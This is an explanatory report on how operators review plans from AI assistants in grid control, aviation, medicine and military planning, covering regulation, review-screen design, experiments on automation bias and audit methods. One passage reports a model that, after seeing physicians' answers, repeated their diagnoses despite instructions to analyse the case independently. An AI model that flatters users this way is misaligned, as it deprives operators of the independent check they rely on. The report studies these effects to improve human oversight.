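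These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them without changing the wording of the article. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months, respectively. The stand-alone group includes systems for critical infrastructure, as Tech Jack Solutions notes, so the earlier date could apply to a power-grid assistant that serves a safety function. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, which would include an army's convoy planner.

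Aviation has older and more specific rules. Elish quotes a US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. The regulation doesn't require the pilot to approve each action the automation takes. US airline rules are stricter about the flight plan itself. Under 14 CFR 121.663, the captain and the dispatcher must both sign the release for a flight, and only if both believe that the flight can be made safely. Two people therefore have to accept the plan before departure, even if the airline lets software write it.

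US regulation 10 CFR 50.54 has long required a licensed operator to be at the controls of a working nuclear reactor and has generally let only licensed operators handle them. Under such a rule, an assistant can recommend an action, but a qualified person has to carry it out. This is a stronger requirement than giving a person the power to stop an action, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator will question the recommendation.

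Defence policy leaves more to the commander. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" as approval of each strike. The directive covers weapons rather than planning software, so any duty for a convoy officer to approve a route would have to come from the army's own orders.

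## Designing the operator's review

In the usual review design, the assistant proposes a complete plan and the operator confirms or rejects it. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the operator may need only one click. Other designs change what the operator sees first or what they must do before approving. Most take more time, and some make people slower to accept good plans as well as bad ones.

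### Confirming a plan for three drones

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system. The operator speaks or draws a request, and a language model writes a program for three drones. One maps obstacles, one looks for survivors with an infrared camera, and one relays radio signals. The operator sees a short summary, the program and, on request, the model's reasoning, and must confirm the plan before any drone flies. If the operator rejects the plan, the model plans again with the objection as a constraint.

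Ji and colleagues describe this as "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution". Sending the approved program straight to the drones does stop the model from changing it after approval, but any error already in the program will still run. The claim holds only if the reviewer finds every error by reading, including a waypoint that takes the relay drone just over 1,000 metres from the base, which makes the mission fail.

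Their own experiment doesn't support that claim. Ten drone operators each flew ten simulated disaster missions with each version of the system, for a total of 100 missions per version. Adding review raised the number of successful missions from 62 to 94, but six missions still failed with review.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from checking the plan. Of the 38 failures without review, 19 involved wind zones, which appeared at random places at least a minute into the mission, so nobody could have found them by reading the program before launch. If review had prevented every other failure and none of these, 81 missions would have succeeded. Since 94 did, operators probably also avoided at least 13 wind failures, either because they had weather information or because they could correct the plan in flight. Ji and colleagues mention an operator ruling out the north-west quadrant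 after a weather alert. Sending such alerts straight to the planner might have achieved much of the same gain.

The review's effect on time and workload is also hard to determine. Missions took 463 seconds with review and 387 without, but the clock also stopped when a mission failed, so the 76-second difference doesn't reflect reviewing time alone. The results table gives a lower workload score with review (28.3) than without (42.8), but the two scores are reversed in the text.

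### The operator decides first

An early suggestion can change both how people see the situation and which plan they choose. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* reports this effect in flight-planning experiments with 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers. One remedy is to have the operator record a decision before the assistant shows its suggestion.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared showing 70 physicians a diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 before and after they gave their own. Physicians who saw the model's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's diagnosis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026). Answering first also took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not a statistically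 significant difference. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

These results are weaker evidence against deciding first than they seem, because the model alone did at least as well as either group. Physicians therefore had more to gain from accepting its advice than from resisting it. An operator whose assistant is often wrong could benefit more from deciding first.

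The trial also exposed a flaw in how the physicians got their second opinion. They pasted their own answers into the model along with the case, and the model's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. The model's list still contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with only 3% when the model had not seen the physician's answers. The instruction was evidently not enough, so software should run the assistant's analysis before giving it the operator's answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also proposes recording both judgements separately, but as an untested idea.

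People may not use good advice once they have committed to an answer. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with help from GPT-5 had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without help and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Clinicians rarely replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

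Cognitive forcing refers to steps that interrupt automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports from earlier work that such steps reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

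Questions about the plan are another form of forcing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed a language model's plans for writing tasks. Some plans had a deliberate fault, such as a missing step. People who answered questions about the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who considered what would happen if a key step changed. Neither group differed clearly from people who got no questions.

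A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results in two ways. In it, the assumption questions more than halved the odds of an accurate judgement compared with no questions, although the group that answered them had the highest raw accuracy. People also judged faulty plans more accurately than sound ones in the adjusted analysis, the opposite of the raw result. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, but Ghosh and colleagues don't mention this. Until somebody resolves the contradiction, the experiment is a weak reason to make operators answer such questions.

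### The assistant criticises the operator's plan

An assistant can also wait for the operator's plan and check it for faults. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes such programs in a review of critiquing systems. These programs can work with limited knowledge, because detecting that a plan breaks a rule doesn't require the ability to make a good plan. The review recommends them for open-ended tasks where people are unwilling to hand over the decision.

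Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, found that medical laboratory technologists using an early critiquing program misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than technologists with no computer support. The experiment did not compare criticism with a recommendation.

Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, describe an experiment in which people chose investment funds for a client with one of two language-model assistants. One recommended funds, and the other asked for the person's plan and reasons and then added comments. People who got comments ended up with slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. But people were evenly split on which assistant they preferred, and they found the recommendations more actionable and a better source of new ideas.

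Writing out a plan takes effort, and comments can arrive after somebody has already decided. Zhang and Reicherts think the best time to comment is when the person has a rough idea but is still weighing it. Some participants wanted to enter their trades directly and type only the reasons. A grid operator could similarly pick an action from a menu, which would take seconds.

Criticizing the operator's plan may not be enough if the plan is poor to begin with, and a language model that has seen the plan tends to agree with it. The solver should therefore always compute its own plan, so that the assistant can report how much worse the operator's plan is in cost and risk.

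### Evidence without a recommendation

The assistant can also present evidence and leave the judgement to the operator. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this on 290 people using word puzzles. Each person saw 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. Some got a recommendation from a simulated assistant that was right 70% of the time, while others got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainty.

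Overall accuracy was about the same, but people with recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measured this with two quantities from signal detection theory:

```
sensitivity   d' = Z(H) − Z(F)
threshold     c  = −0.5 × [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]
```

H is the share of real themes that people accept, and F is the share of false themes that they accept. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d' means that people are better at telling real themes from false ones, and a lower c means that they are more willing to accept a theme, whether real or false. Compared with having no assistant, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. It was 0.09 lower with evidence alone, but that difference could be chance, as could the difference between evidence alone and a recommendation.

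A lower threshold isn't always worse. The estimated starting threshold (c) was 1.16, which is very cautious. If d' is 1, for example, lowering c to 0.82 raises the share of false themes accepted from 5% to 9% and the share of real themes accepted from 25% to 37%. Withholding the recommendation would avoid the extra wrong acceptances but lose the extra right ones, which suits plans where a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection.

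Participants also spent longer on each puzzle with evidence alone (48.5 seconds) than with a plain recommendation (28.9 seconds). Giving participants arguments on both sides involved a similar trade-off in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

### Help that starts before the emergency

The evidence closest to an operator's work comes from *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024). Thirty-two airline pilots flew a simulated Airbus and chose where to divert in three situations. All had a table of nearby airports with the weather, runways and remaining fuel. Some also got recommendations, which came from a scoring formula, not a language model. Others got hints, red or yellow highlights on possible problems, which they could study while the flight was still normal.

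In one situation, a power cut closed Hamburg airport an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other aircraft that would also divert there. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table.

| What pilots had besides the table | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 8 |
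| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints before the emergency, recommendations during it | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between one and six is statistically significant. The difference between six and three could easily be chance, so the experiment gives weak support for combining hints with recommendations. It gives better evidence against recommendations alone. Two pilots who saw only recommendations did think of the traffic, but both had ignored the recommendations at first.

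Hints can also mislead. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. One pilot considered the wet runway acceptable but still looked at Hanover because red "doesn't look so good". A highlight works partly as a recommendation, so the threshold for showing one needs as much care as the solver's goals.

The added help saved time in some situations. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three kinds of help decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than pilots with only the table. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with the combination decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was not significant at the usual level. Many of those pilots had already chosen an airport for such an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. In the Hamburg case, where nobody was in a hurry, decision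 times did not differ clearly.

All the pilots accepted the hints, but 17 welcomed recommendations and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty of the 32 found it most useful to have so much information in one place, which the plain table also provided. An organisation should therefore build a good display of the situation first and add recommendations only if they improve on it.

Step-by-step help has drawbacks outside the cockpit too. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), an experiment with 800 people, compared a finished AI analysis with one that people built up by choosing which questions to pursue. The finished analysis may cover more, but people mostly just read it. Building one up step by step takes continued work, and the result may remain incomplete.

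### Several plans and a second check

Showing two plans side by side lets the operator see the trade-off between them. The plans must differ in a way that matters, such as one route being faster and the other safer, because a solver's three best plans may be almost identical. The assistant can use the solver to find the best plan and then the best one that uses a different road or power line.

Operators can treat a list of plans as a single recommendation. Zhang and colleagues' system marked as many as three airports, yet six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic. During the heart attack, many pilots considered only the first airport on the list. The order of the plans therefore matters most when time is short. The experiment did not vary the number of plans, so it can't show whether a longer list helps.

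A second person can also check the plan. Two people who each miss 40% of wrong plans would together miss 16% if their mistakes were independent. If the second person trusts the first one's signature, the two still miss 40%. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error, which is a reason to have the second reviewer work alone and give a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. A second review doubles the reviewing time, so it suits only the most dangerous plans.

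An independent program costs much less to run, but it can't check the plan against what the operator meant, which a second language model can try to do. Hildebrandt (2026), who proposes a design for air traffic control in *Governing the Transition to Action*, suggests that safety-critical systems may need agents built on different models, because agents that share a model probably make related errors.

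### What "The Competence Shadow" implies for the order of work

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) presents a formal model of how the order of work affects safety engineers. These engineers list the ways a machine, such as a care robot, could hurt someone. The "shadow" consists of the hazards an engineer fails to consider after starting from an AI's list.

The main example assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's list, four effects reduce the chance of finding hazards the AI missed. The list narrows what the engineer looks for (a factor of 0.8), and checking it leaves only 30% of their effort for new hazards (0.3). The engineer also drops some findings that the AI doesn't share (0.7), and managers cut the review time because the AI was quick (0.6).

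```
AI first:      0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85)  =  68%
person first:  0.85 + 0.15 × (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65)              =  90%
```

In the second line, the AI looks for gaps in the engineer's list. One 0.7 allows for the AI staying too close to that list, and the other for the engineer rejecting some of its additions. In the model, if three engineers and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, they find 88%, and if the AI only does supporting work such as formatting, the engineer finds 84%.

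Siddique chose these factors as plausible illustrations and did not measure them, so the percentages show only what follows from the assumptions. The comparison is also uneven, because the person-first formula leaves out the time cut that the paper includes in its description of that arrangement. Applying the same cut would reduce the engineer's own share from 85% to 51% and the total from 90% to 67%, slightly below the AI-first result. Under these assumptions, having the person go first is better only if the person has enough time.

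The 88% for separate work has a similar problem, since it compares three engineers with one reviewer. By the paper's formulas, three reviewers who start from the AI's list would find 73%, and one engineer working separately from the AI would find 84%. Separate work is still clearly better. But that 84% is lower than the 85% the engineer finds alone. Adding the AI's list can't reduce what the engineer found, so the formula's allowance for shared blind spots doesn't fit the other numbers.

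Siddique also calculates how good the AI must be for an engineer reviewing its list to find as many hazards as one working alone. The paper gives 74%, but its formula gives 84%, so the case against starting from the AI's list is stronger than Siddique claims. The paper's model counts hazards found but not false alarms, so it can't show which arrangement is best overall.

Before seeing the plan, operators can note the dangers that the risk model leaves out, so that reading the plan can't make them forget those dangers. This takes much less time than planning independently.

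### A review screen for an overloaded power line

In an invented example, a power line becomes overloaded at 14:00 and the operator has 20 minutes to relieve it. The solver finds two plans. Plan A raises output at one power station and lowers it at another. Plan B switches off a different line, which costs nothing but leaves the town of Millbrook supplied by a single line for four hours. The screen shows the parts below in order, and the plans stay hidden until the operator has filled in the second part.

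```
1  SITUATION   Line 12 at 104% of its limit; below 100% needed by 14:20
               Data 40 seconds old; generation and demand match within 3 MW

2  YOUR VIEW   Anything today the system may not know?  [storm at Millbrook]
               What do you expect to do?                [switch a line]

3  PLANS                        A: move generation    B: switch a line
               Line 12          96%                   88%
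               Extra cost       $12,000               none
               Millbrook        two lines             one line
               Millbrook risk   not on one line       0.9% (0.09% without storm)
               Time needed      6 minutes             2 minutes

4  OBJECTION   You expected B. In a storm, its expected loss is $46,000.

5  APPROVE     Plan [ ]    Towns left on a single line: [ ]

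   NO ANSWER BY 14:12: the system starts plan A
```

The review presents the situation first because people seem to give an AI's summary more weight when they read it before the evidence. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed people more when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Buying a product is very different from running a grid, but the pilots' experience with recommendations suggests a similar effect.

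The operator's note about the storm changes which plan is better. Millbrook's remaining line fails about twice a year, so its chance of failing within four hours is 2 × 4 / 8,760, or 0.09%. If the company puts the cost of a blackout at $5 million, plan B's expected loss is about $4,600, which is less than plan A's cost of $12,000. If storms make failures ten times as frequent, plan B's expected loss rises to about $46,000 and plan A is better. The risk model does this calculation. The assistant only matches the operator's note to the right setting and shows that it has done so.

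Before approving a plan, the operator must name any town that it would leave on a single line. A tick box marked "I have reviewed this plan" would be quicker, but people can tick it without reading the plan. The question should change with the plan, or operators will memorize the answer. The system should omit the question for small plans that are easy to undo, since frequent questions could cause the alert fatigue that physicians report.

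Conventional software blocks approval in any of these cases:

- Generation and demand differ by more than 10 megawatts, as they did in GridMind's log.
- The data are more than five minutes old.
- A separately written power-flow program disagrees about the load on line 12 by more than two percentage points.
- The plan breaks a hard constraint.
- The plan has changed since the operator opened it.

The screen shows which check failed and lets the operator run the solver again. If the data are still stale or the programs' results still differ, a supervisor can override the block and record a reason. Nobody can override a hard constraint from this screen.

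An operator with only two minutes to act would have no time for the second part, so the screen should open with the situation and the plans together and leave out the question about the operator's expected action. Hildebrandt's design adjusts in a similar way. Depending on severity, time and whether the action is reversible, it informs the controller, recommends an action, recommends it urgently or asks the controller to confirm it with a single action. It never acts alone, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart. But the aircraft keep converging if the controller doesn't respond, so a design without automatic action also needs another person it can alert.

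On the grid, plan A takes six minutes, so it must start by 14:14. The screen sounds an alarm at 14:08 and calls a second operator. If neither operator answers by 14:12, the system starts plan A. The company approved this fallback in advance because it keeps every town on two lines and is easy to reverse. The assistant can't replace it with another plan, since ignoring the screen would then amount to approving the assistant's choice.

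The software tests the fallback every minute while the operator is deciding. If a power station fails at 14:05 and plan A no longer works, the operator needs to know at once, while there is still time to use plan B.

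## Testing with operators and monitoring in use

Nobody can know whether the screen for the overloaded power line helps operators until operators have used it. An organisation has to separately test the assistant alone, the operator alone, and the operator with the assistant. The first two tests are easier to run, but they can't predict the result of the third.

### Why separate scores don't predict the joint result

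Suppose an assistant picks the right convoy route 90% of the time, an officer picks it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 requests:

```
both right                  72
only the assistant right    18
only the officer right       8
both wrong                   2

right together = 72 + a × 18 + b × 8
```

Here a is how often the officer switches to the assistant's route when only the assistant is right, and b is how often the officer refuses to switch when only the officer is right. The pair could be right from 72% to 98% of the time, depending on a and b. For the physicians who used CORA, a was about 64% and b about 65%. At those rates the officer would be right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the assistant alone. Testing the officer and the assistant separately measures neither a nor b.

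A joint test therefore has to mix known errors with sound advice, as the laboratory experiments did. For example, twenty officers could each plan 40 trips in a simulator, half of them with the assistant, in random order. The testers would put an error in ten of each officer's 20 assisted plans. If the officers caught 120 of these 200 errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% range of about 53% to 67%. The true range would be somewhat wider, because some officers are better at catching errors than others. The testers would use the ten sound plans to measure how often officers reject good advice, and the unassisted trips to measure how well they plan by themselves.

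### Simulated operators

Experts' time is expensive, so some researchers use software in their place. *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, by Xue, Verma and colleagues, describes two such agents built in a NASA project on air traffic control. One turned controllers' instructions into commands for a flight simulator and got 71% of them right. The other acted as the controller and steered one aircraft past five others. It used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which the team trained further by trial and error.

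After training, the GPT-2 agent got its aircraft to the destination without a collision in 94.8% of 1,000 simulated flights, up from 65.9% before. The 96.1% in the paper's abstract is the score of a much smaller neural network that isn't a language model. The team hadn't yet joined the two agents into one system, so there is no joint result even for the software.

Xue and colleagues intend their simulated controllers for simulation, training and trying out designs, not for replacing certified controllers. Simulated operators are useful for finding commands that fail or screens that freeze, but they can't show how much real controllers would rely on an assistant. The GPT-2 agent receives no recommendation that it could accept or reject. Separate software tells it when two aircraft are in conflict, so fatigue or workload can't make it overlook one.

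To avoid testing real operators, researchers could build a simulated operator that does receive advice, but its design and training would determine how often it accepted bad advice. The researchers would still have to test real operators to find out whether they accept bad advice at the same rate.

### The Air Force's DASH exercises

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three exercises, called DASH, in which software and military staff planned the same kinds of operation. Each software team had about two weeks to build its tool. In DASH-2, the task was to match weapons and aircraft to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes.

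Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the general described the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. This error is silent because only someone who thinks of the weather would notice it. The general concluded that a person would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

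That check takes up much of the time the software saves. If an operator needs a minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole process takes about ten minutes instead of 16. The operator could stop at the first good plan, but would then get little benefit from the other nine.

The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person would need 100 hours to review 6,000 solutions at a minute each, so software would have to discard most of them first.

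Both accounts may be true. If the staff's plans also failed about 30% of the time, the software could match the staff and still produce many unworkable plans. But Henley gives no accuracy figure for the staff. The exercise also included the joint test, which compared staff working alone with staff using the tools. A research unit recorded the operators' performance and workload, but the Air Force's account includes no figures from those records.

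DASH-3, held in September 2025, involved American, Canadian and British staff and more complicated plans, such as an airstrike with refuelling and jamming support. The Air Force's account of it, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), contains the best-known result of the series.

| | Best software | Military staff |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | Under one minute | About 19 minutes |
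| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |

The comparison that produced the gap of 49 percentage points favoured the software in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the exercise, explained some of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave staff problems outside their normal training, put them under time pressure and had them use unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had first reformatted all the data and reworked the text. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

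The 97% is also the best score among tools from seven teams, and the highest of several scores is partly luck. If all seven tools had a true accuracy of 90% and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best would score about 97% on average. Luck of that size couldn't explain the gap with the staff, but it could make the winning tool look much closer to perfect than it is. In this example, its true error rate would be 10%, more than three times the measured 3%. The published accounts give neither the number of plans nor the other tools' scores, so the size of this effect is unknown.

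The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The general's example of an error in DASH-2 was about weather. The 97% therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed the kind of error that made him want a person to check.

Henley gives viability figures for the software alone (97%) and for people alone (48%), but not for staff who used the tools in DASH-3. One lieutenant said that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and that this increased her trust. Her remark suggests that people would edit the plans, and edits by people whose own plans were viable 48% of the time could make the software's plans better or worse.

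It's also unclear how much the exercises show about language models. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3 but that the risk needed watching, particularly with language models. This implies at least some tools used such models or might in future. The Air Force didn't name the companies or describe the winning tool, which could have been a conventional solver.

### Air traffic agents and the trainee's exam

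Comparing an assistant with an operator requires one standard for both. For *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) took their standard from the five-month basic course at NATS, the main air traffic control company in the United Kingdom. They rebuilt the course's simulator exercises so that software could take them. Human instructors did the marking, which is what "human in the loop" means in the title, but no controller approved the software's instructions.

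Hawk, one of the two agents tested, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for the most efficient set of flight paths. Neither is a language model. Each agent controlled air traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers hadn't seen. Instructors watched, graded each skill on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. A certified assessor then read all the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent passes only if every skill is satisfactory.

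| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades are the most useful result because they reveal a problem that a count of incidents would have missed. Aircraft on this course must stay five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and according to the assessor's comments, both agents kept them that far apart. But the assessor also found that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times. Trainees learn to give instructions that stay safe even if no others follow. For example, a controller can stop a climbing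 aircraft 1,000 feet below another one until their paths have crossed. An agent that lets it climb because the forecast paths just miss each other is relying on a forecast that wind or a slow pilot could make wrong.

Planning assistants can be right by luck. If a convoy takes a route with a 6% risk of failure and arrives before dark, the trip is recorded as a success, as about 94 of every 100 such trips will be. Examiners who read the plan can object to the route before a trip fails.

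Instructors can grade the same run differently. To measure how much they agree, the researchers had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs by trainees or agents. Agreement was 0.64, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This is well above chance, but a single instructor's grade is still fairly unreliable. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees.

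Three half-hour exercises are also a small sample. Hawk's developers revised it after reading detailed comments on the first round, and the second round seems to have used the same three exercises, so some of its improvement may not carry over to new ones. The trial tested the agent alone, but the same exam could serve for the other two tests, since trainees already take it alone and could take it again with an agent's advice.

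### The FAA's planning tool

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began limited use of a planning tool called SMART around Washington, D.C. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes software that combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. The software predicts where traffic will exceed capacity, so that staff can change schedules and routes hours or days ahead. *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (Reuters, 2026) reports a contract worth $875 million over 12 years with Air Space Intelligence, which makes Flyways, the route optimiser Alaska Airlines tried.

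People decide at two points. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that staff at the FAA's command centre in Virginia receive the recommendations and pass them to controllers, who can follow or ignore them. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reports the FAA's assurance that controllers keep complete authority. As with any second check, the two reviews add safety only if neither group relies on the other's review.

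The tool plans in advance, which limits the harm a bad recommendation can do. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a planning layer and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A mistake would be more likely to delay flights than to cause a collision, though a bad plan could still overload a controller. The Air Current quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that a controller could learn of a conflict up to two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes. That would leave time for a proper review.

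Airlines' questions were mostly practical. According to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico, airlines still didn't know after three months of near-weekly meetings whether they could opt out, whether controllers themselves would use the tool, or whether airline staff needed training. They also feared that it would cancel or move flights to relieve bottlenecks, but worried less after officials told them that use would be limited at first. In June, the head of the airlines' trade group had praised the project in the FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

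Other critics objected that the tool won't solve bigger problems in air traffic control, as Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, was sceptical of the launch, but that a conversation with the FAA's administrator relieved some of his worries.

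The FAA's descriptions of SMART mention AI but not a language model. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the administrator describes the approach as predictive analytics, which doesn't require a language model. SMART may contain one, for example to summarise its forecasts, but nothing the FAA has published shows that it does. Its record so far is therefore evidence about planning tools in general, not about assistants that converse with operators.

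The administrator has promised a 90-day test before any wider launch. If the test began on the launch date, it will end around 20 December. Fewer delays during the test would be weak evidence by themselves, since weather and traffic also change. The FAA could learn more by comparing flights whose controllers accepted a recommendation with similar flights whose controllers didn't, and more still by withholding recommendations on randomly chosen days.

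### The school in Minab

The most serious accusation of over-reliance on AI in planning concerns a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that about 120 children were killed. Palantir's military system, Maven, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. Press reports citing American officials blame the school strike on old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

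Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

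These statements contradict one another less than they seem to. Software that works as designed can still present an old record of a building, and the person who makes the final decision can rely too much on what it presents. Old intelligence could also have led to the same strike without any AI, in which case the main fault would lie with whoever failed to update it.

The pace of the strikes doesn't show whether people deferred to AI either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but ten teams sharing the work would each have had about 14 minutes per target, and a hundred teams nearly two and a half hours. The inquiry would need to establish how long the reviewers of this target had, what their screens showed about the age of the data, and who received the warnings. Until it publishes such findings, the case isn't evidence that people deferred to AI here, or of how often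 they do so in general.

### Logging decisions and their outcomes

An organisation can avoid that uncertainty by recording each decision when somebody makes it. An invented entry for the convoy might look like this:

```
Plan 412    route A, 2.0 hours, 6% risk (limit of 10% assumed by assistant)
Decision    rejected after 74 seconds; officer chose route B
Reason      "6% is too high for this cargo"
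Shown       copy of the screen; road data from 4 May
Versions    language model, prompts, risk model, solver
Outcome     B arrived after 2.7 hours, no incident
Replay      A was open all day; trip would have taken 2.1 hours
```

The replay line is there because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the officer was right to override the assistant. The trip on route B ended safely, but a trip on route A might have too. Afterwards, software can simulate both plans with the weather and road conditions that occurred. For risks such as an ambush, even a replay can't show whether an individual override was right, so the organisation has to judge many overrides together.

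Overrides show only the errors that operators caught. To estimate how many they missed, somebody has to examine a random sample of the plans they accepted. Suppose officers review 400 plans in a month and override 40, and later checks show that 22 of the 40 were wrong. An auditor examines 60 of the 360 accepted plans and finds three wrong ones. That suggests about 18 wrong plans among all those accepted:

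```
catch rate = 22 / (22 + 18) = 55%
```

This estimate is very rough, because three errors in a sample of 60 could come from a true rate between about 1% and 14%. The officers could therefore be catching as few as 31% of the wrong plans or as many as 86%. The other 18 overrides in the same log were needless, since those plans turned out to be sound.

Review time is easier to record but harder to interpret. An officer who approves a three-page plan in five seconds hasn't read it. But a long review isn't necessarily careful, because the officer may have left the screen open while doing something else. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent as long on correct suggestions as on incorrect ones. A fall in review time is a reason to check the catch rate. If officers now take 30 seconds instead of 90 and still catch as many errors, they have probably become faster through practice.

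### Planting known errors

Real errors become too rare to measure as assistants improve. An officer who sees one wrong plan every 50 working days, as in the earlier example, would need about 60 years to see 300. Planting errors solves this problem. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

To find how many planted errors a test needs, suppose that the officer misses a share m of them and that each one is independent of the rest. The chance of catching all n errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that m is below 1%, the test must be long enough that an officer who misses 1% would catch every error less than 5% of the time:

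```
0.99^n <= 0.05
n >= ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1
```

So the officer must catch 299 out of 299. A shortcut, dividing three by the highest acceptable miss rate, gives 300. Any miss makes the test longer:

| To show that the miss rate is below | With no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 errors | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
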